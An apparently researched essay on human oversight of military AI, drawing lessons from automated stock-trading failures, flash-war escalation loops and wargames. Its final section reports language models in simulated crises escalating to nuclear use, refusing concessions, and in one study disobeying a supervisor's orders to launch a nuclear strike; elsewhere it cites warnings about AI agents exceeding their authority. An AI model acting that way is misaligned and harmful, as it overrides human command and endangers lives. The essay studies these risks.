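If 5% of nominations are wrong, a reviewer who clears 20 an hour will see an average of one error an hour. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will see one about every 50 hours, which is more than six eight-hour shifts. The general who asked how to keep a Patriot crew alert for a day of boredom and one minute of panic was describing an extreme version of the same problem, staying alert for rare events.

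*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not cure it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to notice a machine's mistake when the machine has generally been reliable, they have several things to do at once, and their shift is ending. Commanders could give reviewers one job and shorter shifts. How much this would help is uncertain, because the prescribing experiment found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias.

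Skill takes longer to rebuild than attention, which can return after a night's sleep. Like Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) and Pfaff warn that relying on AI can erode the skill needed to supervise it, but neither measures how quickly this happens in a military staff.

If the West Point cadets' unaided accuracy fell from 77% to 60%, and they still switched to wrong advice 8% of the time, they would end up with the wrong answer in about 48% of the cases where the machine was wrong, up from 31%. They would be much worse at reviewing the machine's advice, though no more deferential to it. An officer who has never built a target file by hand may never reach 77% accuracy, so a force would have to keep doing some of the work by hand, and score it, to find out whether its people could still do the job.

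In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) propose treating human judgement as a finite resource. A headquarters that followed this proposal would divide an officer's attention unevenly among 120 target nominations an hour. It might let software handle duplicate entries and empty fields, and reserve the officer for nominations that need judgement, such as an apartment block or a vehicle with an unclear load.

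### Deciding before the machine speaks

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Stein argues that reading the AI's output first gradually changes how reviewers think, in ways that are hard for them to notice. An officer who first sees the label "launcher" will tend to look for features of a launcher.

The cadets answered before seeing the machine's advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a 2014 study in which clinicians did the same. They prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw advice that might be wrong, and could then revise their choice. The advice improved decisions in 13.1% of cases, so people who decide first can still learn from a machine. But neither experiment can show how many errors answering first prevents, because neither had a group that saw the advice first.

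Having reviewers decide before they see the software's recommendation also takes time, because they have to do the work the software was supposed to save. A force could require it for the most dangerous classes of target and for a random sample of the others. It can't catch errors caused by an outdated record that both the reviewer and the software rely on.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airport screening software sometimes inserts images of fake weapons into the pictures of real bags that security staff check. A headquarters could similarly add nominations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. This would keep errors frequent enough to be worth looking for. It would also make the queue less consistently accurate, and Lyell and Coiera's findings suggest that people are more careful under those conditions.

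More importantly, planted errors can be used to measure the unknown term in the formula. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between about 67% and 89%. Commanders could see whether the catch rate falls at night or when the queue gets longer. They would learn nothing about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers may come to recognise the fakes. The system would also need a reliable way to stop an approved fake from reaching a weapon.

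The method suits questions that have a right answer, such as whether a building is a school. Pfaff points out that plans and predictions of enemy intent often have no right answer, even in hindsight, because a failed plan may still have been the best available. Testers could plant a clear flaw in a course of action, such as an aircraft without enough fuel, but not a subtle misjudgement about how the enemy will react.

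### Minimum times, warnings and training

A minimum review time would rule out the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described, but it could not ensure that reviewers used the time well. Reviewing 1,000 nominated targets for three minutes each would take 50 hours, so the rule would force commanders to find more staff or strike fewer targets.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, shows why time is a poor measure of scrutiny. In the first task, participants warned about system errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. They spent only 121 seconds on another level of the information, while the control group spent 234. The warning seems to have changed where people looked, but a supervisor who measured total time would have thought they were checking less. Telling people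 they were responsible for the decision made a smaller difference. Each group had only about 30 members, whose times varied widely, and looking at more detail does not guarantee finding the error. Warnings also lose their effect when they appear too often, as when a Citigroup trader clicked past hundreds of them in 2022.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and the prescribing researchers found that the remedies tested by then had achieved little. Kahn is more optimistic because armed forces have more control than most companies over who uses a system, how they train and what procedures they follow. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that an organisation's efforts can succeed, though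 mishaps remain possible.

These views are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. The West Point result fits this explanation but cannot confirm it. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of working targeting officers, then compare how many planted errors each half caught over several months. It should include missed alarms and count the correct nominations each half rejected, because officers trained to distrust everything would also catch more errors.

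Wood and Rebera consider having another machine do some of the oversight, since it wouldn't get tired or distracted. They add that people can respond to features of a situation that no rule covers. A second program could compare the date of every record with that of the latest photograph, but it would repeat the first program's mistakes if it drew on the same data.

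## How stock trading passed from people to machines

Armed forces publish little about what their software proposes and how people respond. Stock exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a trading failure to the second. Stock trading has also completed a change that military headquarters are now going through, in which people stop approving each action and instead set limits and monitor the software.

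### From the trading floor to microseconds

In the early 1970s, an investor who wanted shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange phoned a broker, whose firm passed the order to a floor broker at the exchange. The floor broker agreed on a price with another broker or the specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trade in that stock orderly. A person on each side had to accept every trade.

The exchange first automated the delivery of orders. From 1976 it sent small orders electronically to the specialist, who still handled each one. Faster delivery made it practical to trade a long list of stocks at once, known as program trading. Some traders used it to exploit gaps between the prices of stocks and the price of index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. Under another strategy, portfolio insurance, pension funds used computers to calculate how many futures to sell as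 the market fell, to limit their losses.

That rule made sense for one fund but not for many at once. Suppose that each 1% fall leads the funds to sell enough to push prices down by a further *r*%. Those falls cause more sales, so a first fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − *r*)%. If *r* is 0.5, the market falls 2%, and if *r* is 0.9, it falls 10%. If *r* reaches 1, each fall causes another just as large, and prices keep falling until other buyers step in.

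On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force blamed much of the selling on portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by formula as prices fall. Economists still disagree about how much it contributed, because foreign markets that hardly used it also crashed. People still placed and accepted orders that day, but this did little to slow portfolio insurers' selling, because their staff were following the formula.

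During the 1990s, electronic networks began to match buyers and sellers without a trading floor. In 2001, American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. This cut a dealer's profit on each trade and favoured firms that could make many trades cheaply. But other markets still could not trade at a worse price than one quoted on the New York floor, even if a person there took several seconds to honour the quote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted rules in 2005 that ended this protection for manual quotes.

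The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) describes this as an important reason the New York exchange began offering fully automated access to its quotes. The exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Even so, its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%.

Competition could remove people from stock trading one step at a time, without anyone deciding whether the market as a whole should run without human approval. A broker who had someone check each order for ten seconds would lose customers to a broker who didn't, even if the check caught some mistakes, because customers could see a trade's price and speed but not the errors the check had prevented. Each firm therefore had good commercial reasons to automate one more step.

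By 2010, trading had accelerated "from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds", according to the SEC (2010). A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, and a program that responds in 100 microseconds could act 2,000 times in that interval. So traders now work "on the loop", as the military calls it, by choosing a strategy, capping the program's positions and losses, and stopping it if something looks wrong.

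Investors have mostly gained from automated trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions. It adds that, according to some studies, certain types of algorithm may worsen periods of unusual stress.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to that report, the selling program targeted 9% of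 the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The program's flaw is that it paces its sales by trading volume, which can rise without new buyers. Sellers use this method to avoid swamping a quiet market, and it works as long as high volume means that many investors want to buy. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay on autonomous weapons, leaves out this flaw by describing the instruction as selling as fast as possible.

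High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, absorbed some of the early selling, but they avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell. By 2:45:28, Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

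At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, would move the E-mini more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause no trades take place, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price, as it does each morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise. By 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the fall.

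The pause covered only the futures. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, E-minis were already rallying while several large stocks kept falling. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15. Thirty-nine seconds later, shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders behind these trades came from ordinary customers, including stop orders meant to protect them from losses.

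### What caused it?

Investigators still disagree about what caused the crash, even with a record of every order. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says official investigations found that high-frequency algorithms were the primary drivers. That claim is stronger than the passages that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, which start with the large sell order. Their analysis found that the fast traders behaved the same way during the crash as they had over the previous three days. The fast traders could still have made the crash worse, because they normally buy just before prices rise and sell just before prices fall, and this could do more damage when hardly any buyers are left.

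In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. He had practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his layered sell orders that day were worth $170 million to over $200 million, or 20–29% of all sell orders on the book. He admitted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

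Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every displayed order and found that imbalances between buy and sell orders at prices as far from the market as his had almost no effect on later prices. He had also cancelled his layered orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began. His admission shows what he did and intended, but he knew no better than anyone else how thousands of other programs had reacted. The data fit the official account of a large sell order in an unsettled market, and Aldrich and colleagues could reproduce this in a simulation, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

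Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, puts more weight on the links between markets. Traders normally buy whichever is cheaper, the E-mini or a fund that holds the same stocks, and sell the other, which keeps the two prices in line. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* explains that this trade broke down just before prices collapsed, so the large seller could sell only to buyers in its own market. Yueshen estimates that selling this way cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its contracts. Even so, he writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

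The pause may not have ended the crash either. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the stock fund had been reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the pause, so the return of reliable data might explain the recovery, or both the pause and the data might have been necessary. Whatever ended the crash, the selling program did exactly what its users had told it to do, so someone watching it for a malfunction would have found none.

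### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

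In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the software flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. that day, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with the old code. Without its counter, the code kept sending more orders after each customer's order was complete. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which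 made those servers run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales.

The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million cap. At their average pace, they would have passed the cap in about a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system.

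Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. It had also paid for a paper, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, which cautioned that some brokers gave electronic traders market access without adequate real-time controls. The paper supported a rule the SEC was then proposing to address this. According to the SEC (2013), Knight became the first firm charged under that rule and agreed to pay $12 million.

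### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup's London office had far more automatic checks than Knight when a trader there mistyped an order on 2 May 2022, a British public holiday. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units. This created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks.

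The trader checked the size of the order. The screen normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, about $7,684, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the one the trader checked repeated the mistyped quantity.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which stop an order whatever the trader does, and the rest were soft blocks, which ask for confirmation. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports 65 hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft ones. The soft block for the total value indicated only that the system could not calculate it. The trader overrode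 all the soft blocks with one click. A final window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading and still unsold | 42 | $24.6 billion |
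| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value, and the algorithm sold the rest gradually because it was designed to spread orders over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

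The people responsible for monitoring the trading did not stop it. The team that normally monitored internal orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, the stand-ins called other desks and checked the news to find out why. Software used by a second team had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the stand-ins at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed an odd position, found the mistake and cancelled the order.

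A hard block on an order's total value would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had none. Another control suspended a stock if its price moved too far, but staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began in March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed a bad order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

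### Circuit breakers and price bands

After 1987, American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading when a major index falls too far. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The halts give people time to find out what is happening and let buyers return. The breakers tripped in October 1997, under older thresholds, and on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

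Market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell by a little over 9%, and under the rules at the time only a 20% fall could halt trading after 2:30 p.m. But if the threshold is low, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 with a first threshold of 5%. They closed the market early on two of their first four days, and the authorities then suspended them.

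The 2010 crash led American regulators to add circuit breakers for single stocks, which they later replaced with price bands. For most large stocks, exchanges now refuse trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. With Accenture at $39.98, a 5% band would have blocked any sale below about $37.98, including any at one cent.

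Bands don't catch an error that moves prices only a little. Knight's trades contributed to moves of more than 5% in 75 of its 154 stocks, so in many of the others it could have lost a great deal without reaching a band. Pauses can also break the links between markets. On 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points soon after opening, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders then struggled to value the funds and the shares against each other. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* reports that the Bank of England thought pauses on the CME might have amplified a flash crash in the pound in October 2016, because the currency also traded elsewhere.

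These halts depend on an exchange that can stop everyone at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that nobody has that authority on a battlefield.

### Limits, kill switches and cancelled trades

A pre-trade limit works earlier, inside the broker's own systems. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders automatically if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure, but it referred to "processes" for complying and did not state that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake.

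Limits are the least disruptive of these controls because they stop a bad order before anyone trades on it, but firms have to set them sensibly. Citigroup's hard block for a single stock was $2 billion before the incident, and the firm cut it to $250 million within days. A limit also covers only one firm, so it can't prevent a crash in which every firm stays within its own limits.

A kill switch cancels all of a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It can end a failure but can't undo completed trades, and its speed depends on how quickly a person or rule triggers it. Knight's staff kept looking for the fault while the router traded, and the Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the order.

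Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. In 2010 they cancelled those more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who sold at a 59% discount got no relief. Cancellation can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a trader who bought cheaply during the crash and had already sold the shares on. If such traders expect exchanges to cancel their purchases, they have less reason to buy when buyers are most needed. After Knight's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the others had not moved far enough, and Knight bore most of its losses.

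It is hard to tell how well these controls work. Regulators can count halts and blocked orders, but they can't observe the crash that would have happened without them. Markets recovered within the hour in 2010 under much weaker rules, so quick recoveries since then don't prove that the new rules helped. The evidence is clearer inside firms, where an investigator can follow an individual order. At Citigroup, automatic hard blocks stopped $248 billion of mistaken orders that a trader had been willing to send.

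Regulators have since turned their attention to trading programs that learn their own strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all act the same way under stress. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond the authority their users meant to give them. A pre-trade limit would still apply to such programs, because it checks each order regardless of how the program chose it. But it would not detect that 50 firms' models were all selling at the same moment, each within its own limit.

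## Escalation between rival automated systems

Some analysts fear that the automated systems of rival armed forces could set off an accidental war, much as trading programs can together crash a market while each stays within its own limits. They call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. In their scenario, one side's system takes an automatic step, such as jamming a radar. The other side's system classifies the jamming as hostile and responds as its rules allow, and the first system treats that response as a new attack. The exchange becomes a battle before anyone with the power to stop it has worked out how it began, even though both systems worked as designed.

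In 2015, Defense One described how this kind of escalation could happen between computer networks. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's computers, and A's defences counterattack. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds that let each system strike networks it had left alone. Officials in B might notice and want to stop, but that would leave B exposed while A's attacks continued. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side is safer if it carries on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped.

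### When two sensible rules escalate

The same essay gives a real example of such a loop from bookselling. In April 2011, the Amazon price of a textbook called *The Making of a Fly* passed $23.6 million. One seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23.6 million in about 52 rounds, even though one seller undercuts the other every time.

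Now suppose State A answers every attack with one 20% larger, to deter another, while State B answers with one 10% smaller, to calm things down. Each side's gain is the number by which it multiplies the other's attack, so A's gain is 1.2 and B's is 0.9. The exchange grows if the product of the two gains is more than one and dies away if it is less. The table shows hypothetical cases in which A begins by firing 10 missiles.

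| A's gain | B's gain | Product | A's salvo after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | About 101 missiles |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | About 3 missiles |
| 1.2 | 0.92 (0.8, but B overestimates each attack by 15%) | 1.104 | About 195 missiles |

In the first row, the exchange grows tenfold even though B holds back every time. In the last row, B uses the same rule that settled the exchange in the second row, but its sensors overestimate A's actions.

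Speed determines how long people have to change the rules, although it does not appear in the product. In the first row's case, diplomats have a month at one round a day but only half an hour at one round a minute.

People can get into such loops without automated systems. The Forge, an Australian military journal, recounts how Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone in February 2018 and then bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. Russia had time to intervene, and the exchange then stopped.

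Uncrewed weapons could make escalation more or less likely. In wargames and surveys described in The Forge, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that officers retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. The Forge argues that leaders also take more risks when no pilot is at stake. Both effects may have influenced events in 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

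### What markets have and wars lack

Stock markets contain their loops with several controls, and only some of these have a military equivalent.

| Market control | Why it works in a market | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The exchange can stop every trader at once | Nobody can stop both sides |
| Price band | Everyone sees the same price and accepts the same limits | The sides share no measure of escalation |
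| Pre-trade limit | A firm can block its own orders | A force can cap its own automatic fire |
| Kill switch | A firm can stop its own program | A force can do the same, but the enemy may keep firing |
| Cancelled trades | An exchange can reverse a mistaken sale | Nobody can reverse a death |

Market controls that depend on an outside authority do not carry over to war, but pre-trade limits do, because a firm applies them to itself. They also had the clearest record of the controls at Citigroup. A kill switch is more dangerous to use in war than in trading, because a ship that stops its defences early may sink, whereas a trader who stops early loses money.

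Markets also have buyers who profit by stepping in when prices fall too far, whereas an enemy gains by pressing its advantage. Enemies are also less likely to believe each other's explanations. The United States insisted that it had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 by accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

### Brakes on a flash war

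War itself limits escalation in some ways. One limit is the supply of missiles, but it takes effect late. If State A owns 200 missiles, the growing exchange in the first row of the table ends in the 13th round because A has run out. By then the two sides have fired about 380 missiles in total.

Distance between the two sides can slow escalation early on. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres. If each side waits for the other's missiles to land before it responds, 30 rounds, each with one strike from each side, take 40 hours. The delay nearly disappears if the systems respond as soon as they detect a launch.

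Most of the automation now in service is also local and defensive. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), in *The Machine Beneath*, describe the close-in guns on American warships and a similar system, C-RAM, that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Two ships with such guns could sail side by side without triggering each other's guns, because neither gun's fire is an attack on the other ship. A gun that wrongly shot down a patrol aircraft could start a crisis, but people would decide how to respond.

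Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that forces have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. He thought it would take several decades for swarms of drones to fight each other along a whole front. Governments may also choose not to use such weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the United States unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

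These brakes hardly work on computer networks, where an attack arrives almost at once and is easy to repeat. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous there. If a flash war in the strict sense is possible with today's technology, it would most likely start in cyberspace.

### Escalation with people in the loop

Price and colleagues, three American officers, wrote a story about a slower kind of flash war in which people approve every use of force. At 4:35 one morning, a Chinese vessel sinks after a collision in the South China Sea. China's advisory software cannot fire weapons, but it raises readiness in support functions such as logistics and power supply. The American software reports this as a possible sign of attack, and at 5:15 American leaders order a show of force. The Chinese software reports the show of force as preparation for a strike. At 5:20 Chinese leaders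 approve a pre-emptive attack, and by 6:24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. Its leaders also act in ways that suit the plot, which mentions no call between the two governments. But the mechanism is coherent, because human approval does not break a loop if the evidence each person sees consists largely of the other side's automatic reactions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes a similar point about a commander who has only minutes to act on a warning that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan. With no time to verify the warning, the commander might simply follow the software's advice.

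### People playing against imagined machines

The best-known wargame on this subject appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2020. The players simulated a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and Japan all had large automated forces.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of a wargame, Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the two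 countries' fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The moves in the game support the point about signals better than the point about speed. The Americans could not tell what the destroyer was for, and China may have seen little risk in attacking unmanned vehicles. But no move in the account seems to depend on a machine acting within seconds, and the side that sank the submarine had kept people in charge of its decisions. That side behaved less aggressively overall and also lost the initiative. RAND called the study exploratory, and the outcome of a single game depends heavily on who plays it.

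CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from 2023. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS told a randomly chosen group how much AI the rival had and left the others uncertain. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices. Most players combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy with economic measures, and looked for ways to calm the crisis.

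This counts against the idea that leaders will panic because a rival has AI. But it is weak evidence about flash wars, because CSIS scripted the rival's moves in advance, so no feedback loop could form. The groups were also small, at about 15 people each, so the test would usually miss even a doubling, from 30% to 60%, in the share who chose a particular response.

### Language models in command

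Other researchers have let language models play the leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted for invented nations. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were more common. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found cases in which a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike. They also found that models with better reasoning were no safer.

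In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced an intention. It then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

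In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a fixed last turn. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have thought it restrained. Payne cautions that the two kinds of game also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. The deadline limited the number of turns but not the model's time to think, so the result does not show how a model would behave in a crisis that lasts seconds.

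The rules of the game encouraged escalation because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won. Payne also included random accidents that could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps but never lower it. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents and notes that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11% of its actions, whereas the 95% figure is a share of games.

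In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and varied the country and wording to collect about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2% of the time and to threaten it 8% to 22% of the time.

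GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games. The rest is probably due to the scoring and to having an opponent that retaliates.

The benchmark also suggests that a model's gain, as defined above, varies. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

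Neither study compared its models with people. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 and found that the models of the time were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave but reveal very little about how human leaders would. They suspect the models escalate because they learned from a literature that dwells on threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about Arctic defence, similarly finds that an AI playing a state can be too rational and can overlook the psychology of that state's leaders.

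These objections weaken the studies as forecasts of war, but they matter less for predicting what advice a model might give a headquarters. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. None of the experiments let automated weapons on opposing sides react to each other, so the strict flash war argument still rests mostly on reasoning and on the analogy with markets.

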